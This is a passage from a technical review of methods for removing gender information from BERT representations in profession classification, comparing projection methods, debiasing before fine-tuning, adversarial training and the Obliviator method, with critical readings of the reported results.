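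The true leakage is probably higher. Avitan and colleagues fitted the removal method and trained the final network on the same biographies, a practice Naowarat and colleagues warn about. They had only 7,200 training biographies, while the vectors had between 896 and 5,376 numbers. By the formula above, sampling error alone would leave enough linear signal after LEACE that a probe trained on plenty of new biographies could reach about 64% accuracy with the smallest vectors and about 80% with the largest. MANCE's later edits might remove some of that signal, but the experiment wasn't designed to check.

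The researchers also picked the best editing step for each model by its score on the test set, which makes the results look better than they would on new data. The final network sometimes failed to learn. On Gemma-3-12B, it scored 53.9% after LEACE but 60.6% after they had deleted two more directions. Deleting directions can't add information, so the first score must have been too low. A score at the baseline is therefore weak evidence that gender is gone.

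*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) proposes LEOPARD, a method that doesn't require training one gender classifier after another. It looks for a projection that makes the whole distribution of women's vectors match that of men's. It measures the mismatch with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The user chooses how many directions to keep, and keeping fewer risks losing more information unrelated to gender. A second version applies LEACE first, because in practice the distributions match only approximately, which doesn't guarantee equal averages.

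LEOPARD works on vectors from frozen, pretrained models. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on several datasets, including the biographies. They report better non-linear removal than with earlier methods, though the classifiers trained afterwards were moderately less accurate.

The other method replaces the projection with a pair of neural networks. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to turn each vector from a pretrained language model into a new one that is statistically independent of gender. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the original vector from the new one and the person's gender. If the reconstruction is perfect, the encoder can't have lost any information except gender. The training uses no profession labels.

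On BERT vectors of the biographies, Simai and colleagues achieved a better trade-off between hiding gender and keeping profession than Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, even when Obliviator used profession labels. They also prove that the new vector keeps as much information as any gender-free vector could if the reconstruction is perfect and the new vector is fully independent of gender. The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, and it is clearly false for professions.

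Removing gender completely limits how accurate any profession classifier can be. If women's and men's vectors have identical distributions, a classifier must label the same share of women and men as nurses. Suppose again that 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, with equal numbers of each. A classifier that labels half of each group as nurses can be right for at most 70% of each group, and no other share gives higher overall accuracy. After mean projection, a classifier in the same example can still identify the profession of 92% of people, because the projection equalises only the average vectors of women and men.

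The professions in the biographies dataset are less divided by gender than this, so the accuracy ceiling is higher. But fine-tuning is meant to improve accuracy, which makes a classifier more likely to reach that ceiling. The accuracy losses that Avitan and colleagues measured in models without profession training may therefore understate the loss from removing gender completely from a fine-tuned BERT.

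## Debiasing the pretrained model first and fine-tuning it afterwards

A single model debiased before fine-tuning could serve many tasks, but on the biographies, most of the benefit disappears during fine-tuning. In one study, researchers projected gender out of a model's word vectors and then trained the model to predict professions. It still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female surgeons, about the same ratio as without the projection. A projection that stays in the network during training seems to work better, though the evidence comes from a different task. The experiments that fine-tuned debiased models date from 2020 to 2024.

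### Why gender may come back

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) makes a practical case for debiasing first. Reducing bias during fine-tuning requires labels for the sensitive attribute in every new dataset, an extra training objective and a fairness measure that suits the task. Many users have none of these. If a model's publisher could debias it once, everyone who downloaded it would benefit.

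*How Far Can It Go?* (2023) sorts debiasing methods by whether they change the pretraining data, the pretraining procedure or the output of the pretrained model. In each case, the model still needs fine-tuning on labelled data.

Profession labels are correlated with gender, so a model can lower its loss by using gender. Suppose again that 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, that everyone else is a surgeon, and that there are as many women as men. If the rest of a biography fits both professions equally well, a model that ignores gender has an average loss of 0.69, and a model that uses it has an average loss of 0.50. If the rest of the biography makes nursing 99% likely, using gender lowers the loss only from 0.056 to 0.048. Training therefore pushes the model to use gender mainly through ambiguous biographies, though clear ones still contribute slightly.

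Debiasing the model also leaves the biographies unchanged, and they usually still contain a name, pronouns and words such as "husband" from which the model can rebuild gender information. Fine-tuning can adjust any of BERT's weights to carry traces of these to the [CLS] vector. Ordinary fine-tuning substantially reduces gender information, as measured by compression, but it starts from a model that encodes gender almost perfectly. A debiased model starts with less gender information, so the same training could increase it.

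### One-off edits and permanent projections

BERT stores one vector for each word or word piece in its vocabulary. A one-off edit replaces every stored vector e with its projection Pe, and training then proceeds as usual. Training can undo the edit, because each step moves the vectors along the gradient of the loss, which will generally have some component in the deleted direction.

A permanent projection is a fixed step in the network. No matter how training changes a vector e, the layers above the projection receive Pe, which has no component in the deleted direction. Training can still strengthen gender information in the remaining directions, as it can with a fixed projection on top of BERT.

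Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment*, tested a permanent projection P that removes the direction "he" minus "she" from BERT's word-piece vectors. Since P(he − she) = 0, the rest of the network receives the same vector for both words. Words such as "mother" lose only the part of their vector that lies along this direction.

The task was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Dev fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, a standard inference dataset, and then tested it on about two million pairs built from templates. In a typical pair, an accountant eats a bagel in the first sentence and a man eats one in the second. The right answer is always neutral, because the first sentence doesn't reveal the accountant's gender. The table shows how often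 the model chose neutral. The figures for random directions are averages over eight directions.

| When the projection was in place | He–she direction deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 39.7% | 39.7% |
| Only at test time | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| During fine-tuning and at test time | 52.6% | 29.6% |

Adding the projection only at test time didn't help. Keeping it in place during both training and testing raised the share of neutral answers by 13 points, and accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test stayed at 90.2%. Dev didn't try applying the projection once and then training normally, but argues that it has to be maintained while training updates the word vectors.

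Dev describes the effect of random directions as negligible, but deleting one throughout lowered the share of neutral answers by ten points. Losing one arbitrary direction out of 768 seems unlikely to cause such a large drop. A more likely explanation is that retraining alone changes the answers to these unusual sentence pairs. If so, some of the 13-point gain could also be due to chance, though the he–she result is still well above both baselines.

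The test also can't distinguish a fair model from one that has lost all information about gender. Dev shows this with an inference model built on GloVe word vectors. The model correctly gave a 97% probability that a sentence about a matriarch implied one about a woman. After the projection, this fell to 16%. Losing such information matters for inference, but much less for predicting professions.

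The effect of projection also depends on which layers it is applied to. In ELMo, an older language model with three layers, removing the gender direction from the output of every layer worked no better than removing a random direction. Removing it only from the first layer, before the model combines words with their context, raised the share of neutral answers from 39% to 50%. The same treatment failed for nationality and religion. Dev suggests, as one possible explanation, that the later layers reintroduce the bias from context.

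### Projections inside BERT

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, placed projections much higher in the network. To find a gender direction g at a given point, they fed BERT pairs of sentences that differed only in gender and extracted the main direction of difference between the resulting vectors. They then replaced each vector h with

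h′ = h − v(h·g)g

Setting v = 1 deletes the direction g completely. In a softer version, v is the share of the variation between the paired sentences that g accounts for, so the method removes less of g when g captures gender poorly. Some versions deleted two directions.

They tried the projection at four locations, working backwards from the output: the final sentence vector, the [CLS] vector from layer 12, the vectors of all tokens from layer 11, and the attention mechanism inside layer 11. Each time they added a projection at an earlier location, they kept the ones closer to the output. With the various settings, this made 74 models.

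To measure bias in the pretrained model, they used BERT's ability to judge whether one sentence plausibly follows another. Their test is a cleaned-up version of StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations. They found that the original scoring counted any preference for the stereotypical continuation, however tiny, and had no control for sentences that are simply more likely. They therefore added a gender-swapped copy of each case and computed

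s = [p(stereotype) − p(anti-stereotype)] + [p′(stereotype) − p′(anti-stereotype)]

where p is the probability that the continuation follows and p′ is the same probability in the swapped copy. Swapping the gender also swaps which continuation is the stereotype, so a sentence that BERT prefers for both genders cancels out. The overall score is the average of s over the most biased tenth of the cases.

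The inference test used 10,824 sentence pairs like the accountant-and-man example. The fairness score multiplies the share of neutral answers by the share of cases in which the answer is the same for both genders. The table shows the best result at each depth. The settings with the lowest stereotype score did not have the highest fairness score.

| Deepest projection | Stereotype score (lower is better) | Fairness score in inference (higher is better) | SNLI accuracy of the fairest version |
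|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.04 | 88.9% |
| Final sentence vector | 0.308 | 0.12 | 84.6% |
| Layer 12 | 0.288 | 0.14 | 86.8% |
| Layer 11 | 0.247 | 0.65 | 83.7% |
| Layer 11 attention | 0.194 | 0.41 | 84.8% |

At layer 11, neutral answers rose from 38% to 80% and agreement between the genders rose from 10% to 81%, while ordinary accuracy fell by five points. This result probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because it is the best of 32 settings.

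But these results don't show that debiasing persists through fine-tuning. Although the abstract is ambiguous, the introduction states that the inference experiments applied the projections to BERT after fine-tuning it, with no further training that could have undone them. The experiment is closer to removing gender from a finished model, except that the projections act inside the network instead of on its output.

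Across 76 models (the 74 and two baselines), the rank correlation between the stereotype score and the fairness score was 0.04. Publishers who want to debias a model in advance could therefore learn almost nothing from a pretrained model's low stereotype score about how fair the inference model would be. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that developers need a separate development set for each task, which weakens the case for debiasing once and reusing the result.

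### The bias transfer hypothesis

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used biographies to directly test what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If the hypothesis holds, changing the bias of the pretrained ("upstream") model should change the bias of the fine-tuned ("downstream") one.

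They used RoBERTa and measured upstream bias with templates such as "she is a nurse". For each profession, they compared how strongly the model associates it with "she" and with "he":

upstream bias = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Here p is the probability the model gives the pronoun when the template names the profession, and π is the probability when the profession is hidden. The downstream measure was the logarithm of the ratio between the true positive rates for women and men. The experiments used a version of the biographies without the identifying pronouns.

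Before fine-tuning, they altered the pretrained model in several ways. One was SentDebias, a projection method, which they applied to the word vectors with an adjustable strength γ:

h′ = h − γ Σ (h·vⱼ)vⱼ

The vectors vⱼ span the estimated gender subspace. Setting γ to 1 gives an ordinary projection, which removes the gender component. The tested values range from −50 to 50. At 50, the gender component reverses direction and becomes 49 times as long.

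The method reduced upstream bias as intended but barely changed the decisions. Male surgeons remained 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be correctly classified. Across the 28 professions, downstream bias at γ = 50 correlated at 0.96 with that of the unaltered model.

A high correlation doesn't prove that the gaps stayed the same size. The results for surgeons are better evidence of whether they did. Removing pronouns from the text may also have made the projection less useful, because they are the words it affects most.

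Steed and colleagues also trained models from random weights, with no pretraining, on the biographies alone and averaged the results of ten trials. Accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for the pretrained model, but the downstream bias had a correlation of 0.93 with that of the pretrained model. These models couldn't have inherited stereotypes from other texts, so the biographies and their labels were enough to produce nearly the same pattern of bias.

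### What the fine-tuning data explain

Steed and colleagues also ran a regression to separate the two possible sources of bias:

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of women + controls

The share of women is the proportion of a profession's biographies that use "she", and the TPR ratio is women's true positive rate divided by men's. Across all the pretrained versions, the coefficient was 0.633 for the share of women (β₂) and −0.018 for upstream bias (β₁). A profession with a ten-point higher share of women had a TPR ratio about 6.5% higher. Reducing upstream bias by 0.3, as the projection did for nurses, was associated with a TPR ratio only 0.5% higher, and for nurses an increase is unhelpful.

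Upstream and downstream bias are correlated in the unaltered model (0.43), but the positive relationship disappears once the regression includes the share of women. Most nurses are women, and both the pretraining text and the biographies reflect this, so a model can learn the association from either.

Balancing the data didn't solve the problem. When the researchers dropped biographies until each profession had equal numbers of women and men, the pattern of bias still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. Gender doesn't help to predict profession in a balanced dataset, so fine-tuning should put little pressure on the model to relearn it. The gaps persisted, which suggests that they also have another source. Steed and colleagues point out that resampling changes how often words occur together but leaves the sentences as they were. If female surgeons' biographies mention different things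 from male surgeons', one group may be harder for a classifier to recognise even when the groups are equally large.

Pretraining mattered more in their second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, where classifiers wrongly flag harmless comments that mention groups such as gay people. The fine-tuning data again had the larger effect, but upstream bias had a clear effect too. After the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned these groups from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model showed nearly the same pattern of bias as before (a correlation of 0.93), while for a model without pretraining the correlation was only 0.09. The pretrained model had evidently learned negative associations during pretraining and kept them when the fine-tuning data contained nothing to replace them. The bias transfer hypothesis is therefore not entirely false. In the biographies task, the fine-tuning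 data contain so much about gender and profession that what the model learned earlier makes little difference.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of this with base-sized BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They added noise to the word vectors or skipped pretraining, and didn't test a debiasing algorithm on the pretrained model. As in the earlier study, downstream bias hardly responded to these changes, the fine-tuning data explained more of it than upstream bias did, and balancing women and men within professions didn't help. (Their abstract gives a different impression, stating that even slight changes to how often terms occur together have a significant effect on a pretrained model.)

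Deleting words did help. Baksi and colleagues searched BERT's vectors for words close to "he" or "she", checked the candidates by hand, and removed the top 75 from the biographies before fine-tuning. In the pretrained model, the gap shrank for every occupation, though they show this in a graph without giving the sizes. The result fits the idea that the wording of the biographies matters more than the number of women and men, but deleting words requires work on each new dataset, which debiasing first was supposed to avoid.

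### Debiasing by training instead of projection

Jin and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different intervention. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing bias, then removed the classification layer and fine-tuned the rest of the model on another dataset without further steps to reduce bias. Their tasks were profession prediction, hate speech detection, toxic tweet detection, and coreference resolution.

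They reduced bias in the first stage with either explanation regularisation or adversarial training. Explanation regularisation uses a list of words, such as the names of religious groups, and penalises the model if removing one of them changes its prediction. Adversarial training trains the model against a classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute. For gender, they used only adversarial training, because explanation regularisation wasn't effective.

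The important baseline is a model that goes through the same two stages without debiasing, since extra training can itself change the bias. Lower figures in the table mean less bias, but the scales differ from row to row.

| First dataset → second task | Ordinary fine-tuning only | Two stages, no debiasing | Debiasing in the first stage | Debiasing in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the biographies → professions in the other half | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
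| Half the Gab posts → hate speech in the other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront posts → hate speech on Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Tweets → toxicity in another set of tweets | 21.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| Biographies → coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | Not reported |

The profession row gives the average difference in true positive rates between women and men, in percentage points. The hate speech rows give the sum of the absolute differences between the false positive rate for each group's name and the overall rate. The toxicity row gives the percentage of tweets in African American English that the model wrongly flags, assuming all the test tweets are harmless. The coreference row gives the difference in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

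For professions, debiasing first lowered the gap from 13.8 to 12.0 points, but two-thirds of that reduction also occurred without debiasing. The remaining 0.6 points are close to the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.5. Adversarial training during the final fine-tuning lowered the gap by 4.2 points. If it achieved a similar reduction in the first stage, the second stage undid most of it, even though both stages used the same task and the same kind of text.

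The Gab result is much stronger. Debiasing accounted for a drop from 17.7 to 10.0, well outside the variation between runs. When the first dataset came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the drop was under two points and within that variation. For coreference, training on biographies first increased the bias, and debiasing reversed only part of that increase. Adversarial training on tweets also gave inconsistent results. It helped when the second set of tweets came from another dataset, but when the two sets were halves of the same dataset, the model wrongly flagged 28.9% of the test tweets, compared with 26.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

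Freezing the debiased model and training only a new classification layer did not consistently preserve more of the benefit. In the toxicity experiment, it raised wrongly flagged tweets from 18.8% to 35.2% and lowered accuracy on the task. It helped in one of the two hate speech experiments and hurt in the other. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less room to adapt and so relies on simple but misleading cues. Bias can return even without fine-tuning the whole model, since a new classification layer can use information the old one ignored.

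To explain why debiasing carried over on Gab at all, Jin and colleagues tracked how much group names influenced the predictions during the second stage, and how strongly a change in the weights would alter that influence. Both were small at the start and stayed small. The first stage had left the model at a point where the new training had little tendency to restore the names' influence.

They also wanted a single model that would reduce several biases at once, which is the strongest case for debiasing first. The results were mixed. When they targeted three biases and used explanation regularisation on two of them, coreference training failed in five of six runs.

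### How far the two studies disagree

The titles and abstracts of the papers by Jin and colleagues and by Steed and colleagues suggest opposite conclusions, but the studies differ in three ways. Jin and colleagues trained the whole model to reduce bias, while Steed and colleagues projected gender out of the word vectors. Jin and colleagues' clearest success was on hate speech, using a list of known words, rather than on gender. They also measured the average size of the gap, while Steed and colleagues relied heavily on correlations, which a small uniform reduction in the gap would not change.

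The two studies' results are close on professions, the only task they share. An improvement of 0.6 points out of 12.6 would barely show in the correlations that Steed and colleagues report. They regard their findings as broadly consistent with the earlier work, because both show that fine-tuning can overwrite biases from pretraining. This overwriting also makes it hard for debiasing to last.

### Counterfactual data

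Counterfactual data augmentation changes the text a model learns from. For a sentence such as "her most significant work is a study of development", it adds or substitutes a version that begins with "his". With enough of these changes, the model sees women and men equally often in each context.

In 2025, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured how much gender information such methods leave in BERT, using the compression score from description-length probing. In the last layer of BERT-large, compression was 23.08 without debiasing and 11.98 when counterfactual data was used throughout pretraining. Extra training on counterfactual data after pretraining reduced it only to 20.34. Unfortunately, most users can do some extra training but can't repeat the pretraining.

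Gender is easy to find even after the larger reduction. At a compression of 11.98, the bits needed to encode each gender label rise from 0.043 to 0.083, which is roughly what a probe with 99% accuracy would need.

Other methods had less effect. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised compression in base-sized BERT from 23.47 to 24.63 when applied to the finished model. A method based on orthogonal projection improved BERT's score on CrowS-Pairs, a test of how often a model prefers stereotypical sentences, from 58.0 to 53.4, where 50 is ideal, but Zakizadeh and Pilehvar judged it ineffective at reducing the gender information in the vectors.

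Compression may be too strict a test for counterfactual data, though. The altered text still contains "he" and "she", and encoding gender helps BERT predict them. The method aims to weaken the link between gender and attributes such as profession. For the biographies, the important question is whether that link stays weak after fine-tuning on texts in which most nurses are women. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned only the ordinary models, not the debiased ones, so their comparison doesn't answer it.

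Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, debiased BERT by training it further with either counterfactual data or increased dropout. They then fine-tuned it on two sets of online comments and tested it for stereotypes. After fine-tuning on Jigsaw, a toxicity dataset, ordinary BERT scored 51.9 on CrowS-Pairs and the version trained with counterfactual data scored 42.4. They treat lower scores as better and conclude that the debiasing was resilient. But a score of 50 means no preference, so the debiased model was further from neutral than the ordinary one, in the anti-stereotypical direction.

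The other test, SEAT, measures how closely a model associates women's and men's names with topics such as family and career. After fine-tuning on the second dataset, RtGender, the model debiased with counterfactual data showed stronger associations than ordinary BERT on all six versions of the test. On one of them, its effect size was 1.96, compared with −0.27 for ordinary BERT. The comparison may be unfair, because the two models had probably learned the task to very different degrees. Ordinary BERT reached only 57% accuracy on RtGender, against 75% for the debiased model.

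## Removing gender during fine-tuning

The usual way to remove gender during fine-tuning is adversarial training, which trains BERT to predict profession while preventing a second classifier from predicting gender. In a 2022 experiment on the biographies, this worked against the second classifier, but new probes still identified gender 98% to 99% of the time. Deleting one direction from a model fine-tuned without adversarial training lowered a probe's accuracy to about 54%.

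### Gradient reversal

The second classifier, called the adversary, sits next to the profession layer and receives the same [CLS] vector. Each training step works as follows:

1. BERT computes the [CLS] vectors for a batch of biographies.
2. The profession layer predicts each person's profession and the adversary predicts their gender. Each has its own cross-entropy loss.
3. Training adjusts the profession layer and the adversary so that each lowers its own loss.
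4. Training also calculates how BERT's weights should change to lower each loss. For the gender loss, it multiplies the result by −λ, so a change that would have helped the adversary now hurts it.

BERT's weights therefore move to reduce

L(profession) − λ L(gender)

while the adversary's weights move to reduce L(gender). A larger λ gives more importance to hiding gender. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced this technique, called gradient reversal, in 2015.

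Adversarial training should work in principle. If the adversary were always the best possible classifier of its kind, BERT could raise the gender loss only by making gender harder for every such classifier to predict. For a linear adversary, the loss is highest when women and men have the same average vector. Mean projection and LEACE make these averages equal directly.

### New probes on the adversarial models

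Ravfogel and colleagues added an adversary to their usual fine-tuning procedure. They tried a linear adversary and a neural network with one hidden layer of 300 units, running each three times. The adversaries always ended with an accuracy below 55%, close to the majority baseline of 53.5%. Researchers commonly take such a score as a sign that the removal has succeeded.

New gender probes, trained after BERT's weights were final, scored 99.40% on the models trained with a linear adversary and 98.01% on those trained with a non-linear one. Profession accuracy was 84.68% with the linear adversary and 83.72% with the non-linear one, compared with 84.71% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training with the non-linear adversary was also less stable. Profession accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.69 points across the three runs, compared with 0.09 without an adversary.

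The adversarial models may even have encoded gender more clearly than ordinary fine-tuned ones. A probe identified gender correctly for 99.4% of biographies in models trained with a linear adversary, compared with about 96% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 96% is the best estimate, because the 85.42% in the same set of results is almost certainly too low. But it comes partly from another study, so the difference is only suggestive.

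### Why defeating one classifier isn't enough

Each training step updates BERT against only the adversary's current weights. These updates can make the adversary fail by rotating the difference between women's and men's vectors until it is perpendicular to those weights, without removing the difference. The adversary must then learn the new direction, and further updates to BERT can rotate the difference again.

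In a constructed example with one coordinate, this pursuit never ends. Let the vector be +g for every woman and −g for every man, and let the adversary multiply it by a weight w. The adversary's loss is log(1 + e^(−wg)). With λ = 1, small training steps change the two numbers at the rates

dw/dt = s·g and dg/dt = −s·w, where s = 1/(1 + e^(wg))

So g² + w² stays constant, and g and w move around a circle. Suppose training starts with g = 2 and w = 0. The adversary learns to use the gap g, so w rises and BERT shrinks g. When w reaches 2, g is 0, but it keeps falling because w is still positive. When w falls back to 0, g is −2. The adversary now gives everyone the same score, even though a new probe could identify everyone's gender.

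Larger training steps make the circle grow, because each step of size η multiplies g² + w² by 1 + η²s². Real training won't follow this cycle exactly, since penalties on large weights counteract the growth and BERT has hundreds of dimensions and a profession loss. But the example shows that an adversary can perform at chance exactly when the gap is widest.

RLACE also alternates between training a projection and training a gender classifier, but Ravfogel and colleagues added a check that the adversarial models lacked. After every thousand batches, they froze the projection, trained a new gender classifier to convergence and recorded its loss. They then kept the projection whose classifier had the highest loss.

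### The earlier warning from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had found the same problem four years earlier in a much smaller network. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the race, gender or age of the tweet's author. The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location. Each dataset had equal numbers of every combination of task label and attribute, so random guessing would be right half the time.

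In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 passes through the data. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On tweets the LSTM had never seen, a new classifier reached 59.7%.

The table shows how well new classifiers could predict each attribute. The last column gives the best result from the stronger setups, which used an adversary with larger hidden layers, a higher λ or several adversaries at once.

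| Task | Attribute | No adversary | One adversary | Best stronger adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 53.2% |

No single setting was best for all three attributes. Stronger adversaries also made training harder. In the sentiment task, the model learned nothing with λ = 5 or with ten adversaries.

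Another experiment is closer to the biographies, because the attribute and the task label were correlated. One race made up 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested new classifiers on balanced data to predict race from the model's representations. Their accuracy was 73.5% when the model had been trained without an adversary and 60.6% when it had been trained with one. Larger adversaries were less effective, with accuracy between 64% and 69%. Five adversaries together reduced accuracy to 58.6%.

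They ruled out overfitting as the main cause, since new classifiers could also recover the attributes from tweets used in the adversarial training. Rare words were partly responsible. When the new classifiers consistently identified the race of a tweet's author correctly, the tweet tended to contain rarer words, which the adversarial training had few chances to correct. Unusual first names might have a similar effect in the biographies, though pronouns are a stronger clue to gender and extremely common.

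One likely reason new probes did so much better on BERT than on the LSTM is that pretrained BERT encodes gender almost perfectly from the start. The biographies used to train BERT also usually reveal gender through a pronoun, whereas even a model trained to predict gender from the LSTM's tweets was right only 67.7% of the time. BERT also trained against the adversary for less time, making fewer than three passes through the biographies.

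### Obliviator: measuring dependence without an adversary

A method can avoid the pursuit by directly measuring how strongly the vectors depend on gender. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) does this with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Obliviator trains small networks on BERT's output without changing BERT's weights. It therefore removes gender after fine-tuning, but its objective resembles that of adversarial training.

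HSIC compares two tables of similarities between people. For n people, K contains the similarity between each pair's vectors and L the similarity between their gender labels. After subtracting the row and column averages from both tables,

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs. The result is high if people with similar vectors tend to have the same gender. If similarity is simply the product of two people's values, HSIC is the squared length of the gender covariance c, which LEACE and mean projection set to zero. With a suitable non-linear measure of similarity, HSIC is zero only when the vectors and gender are completely independent.

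Obliviator trains a network with one hidden layer to minimise

HSIC(Z, gender) − τ₁HSIC(Z, profession) − τ₂HSIC(Z, X) − τ₃HSIC(Z, X′)

Here Z is the network's output, X is the original BERT vector and X′ is the input to the current round. The last three terms reward the network for keeping useful information. Without profession labels, the method drops the second term and relies on similarity to the earlier vectors to preserve profession.

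After 25 to 30 updates, a second step searches for functions of Z that have no covariance with gender but vary strongly with the information worth keeping. The values of these functions become the input to the next round, which trains a new network. A single network without these rounds didn't remove gender completely.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on frozen and fine-tuned BERT, with and without profession labels during removal. They probed for gender with ten non-linear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy of the ten. Obliviator brought gender accuracy close to the majority baseline in all four cases. Using profession labels preserved more profession accuracy on both models, and the difference grew towards the end of the removal.

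Most of their results for the biographies are curves, but a few figures show roughly how much profession accuracy falls as gender is removed. On fine-tuned BERT, profession accuracy was still around 85% when gender accuracy had fallen to about 60%. On frozen BERT, Simai and colleagues report that when gender accuracy had fallen to about 56%, Obliviator's profession accuracy was about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. At the same gender accuracy, their own method had a profession accuracy of about 74%. They argue that Obliviator's measure favours vectors that match a particular notion of similarity, which isn't the same as keeping as much information as possible.

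We can't tell from these figures how much fine-tuning helps, because they come from different stages of the removal, and the frozen and fine-tuned experiments used different splits of the dataset. But it makes sense that fine-tuning would help, especially without profession labels. Profession accounts for most of the variation between fine-tuned vectors, so a method that preserves similarity to those vectors will mostly preserve profession.

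Some of the remaining 60% gender accuracy probably came from profession itself. In a plot of professors and physicians at that stage, women and men in the same profession were indistinguishable, while the two professions were clearly separate. If so, lowering gender accuracy further would mean removing information about profession. Removing gender from fine-tuned BERT took 73 minutes without profession labels and 98 minutes with them, compared with 8 and 12 minutes respectively for frozen BERT. About 95% of the time on fine-tuned BERT was spent lowering gender accuracy from 63% to the baseline.

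One of their checks also applies to adversarial training. After the researchers tried to remove gender with a larger single network, neural network probes scored no better than chance, while a support vector machine reached about 80%. When they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural network probes reached about the same accuracy. The gender information was still present, but the neural network probes had failed to learn it at first.

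### Encoding a feature more and using it less

Unlike adversarial training, which targets the information in the vector, other training methods target the model's decisions and can make the unwanted information easier to extract. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found this with shortcuts in language tasks, but they didn't study gender.

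In natural language inference, the first sentence usually implies the second if it contains all of the second sentence's words, so models learn to rely on this overlap as a shortcut. This shortcut fails for pairs such as "The lawyer who met the judge resigned" and "The judge resigned".

The debiasing methods train a weak model that relies on the shortcut and use its predictions to make the main model concentrate on other examples. In one method, debiased focal loss, each example's loss is

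−(1 − p_weak)^γ log p_main

where p_weak and p_main are the probabilities that the two models give the right answer. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of only 0.01. One to which it gives a probability of 20% has a weight of 0.64.

Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, an inference dataset, and tested it on sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They then measured how easily a linear probe could detect the shortcut from the [CLS] vector. The debiased rows show the version of focal loss that did best on each test.

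| Shortcut | Model | Accuracy where the shortcut fails | Compression | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words overlap | Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.9% | 3.2 | 88.8% |
| All words overlap | Debiased | 75.3% | 4.8 | 93.6% |
| Second sentence appears intact in the first | Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.5% | 3.2 | 91.3% |
| Second sentence appears intact in the first | Debiased | 57.6% | 4.7 | 95.1% |

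Debiasing made the model far less likely to rely on the shortcut and increased compression by about half. Increasing γ, which strengthens the debiasing, raised compression further.

The pattern did not always hold. Improvement on difficult examples correlated positively with compression in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, but some of the correlations were weak, and each was based on only six to eight models. On another inference dataset, SNLI, two of the methods improved the model's answers without making overlap easier to detect.

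A model may need to encode a feature to correct for it, though the paper doesn't test this explanation. Suppose p is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, z is +1 for women and −1 for men, and all four combinations are equally common. The model starts with one coordinate, v₁ = p + z, which it uses as its score for "nurse". The score is two points higher for a woman than for a man in the same profession, and a probe can predict gender from v₁ with 75% accuracy.

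If the model adds a second coordinate, v₂ = z, it can use v₁ − v₂ = p as its score. Gender now has no effect on the decision, but a probe can predict it from the vector with 100% accuracy, because the model has to encode gender clearly to subtract it.

Let d be the average difference between the vectors of women and men in the same profession, and let u be the profession layer's weights for "nurse". Gender shifts the average nurse score by u·d. Training can reduce this shift by shrinking d or by making u and d closer to perpendicular, but only shrinking d makes gender harder to find. A probe could therefore still predict gender with 99% accuracy after training has made the decisions fairer. Jin and colleagues reduced the TPR gap on the biographies with adversarial training.

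### Compared with a projection refitted after training

With adversarial training, trying another λ means fine-tuning BERT again, and the results can vary considerably between runs. A projection takes little computation, and anyone who fine-tunes the model again can refit the projection along with the profession layer. Both approaches need gender labels. Obliviator doesn't change BERT but takes longer than a projection, especially to remove the last traces of gender.

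A projection is also more reliable for linear removal. Mean projection and LEACE always equalise the average vectors for each gender in the data used to fit them. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this, so the only way to check whether it worked is to train new probes. A non-linear adversary could in principle remove information that a projection misses, but it didn't do so on the biographies.

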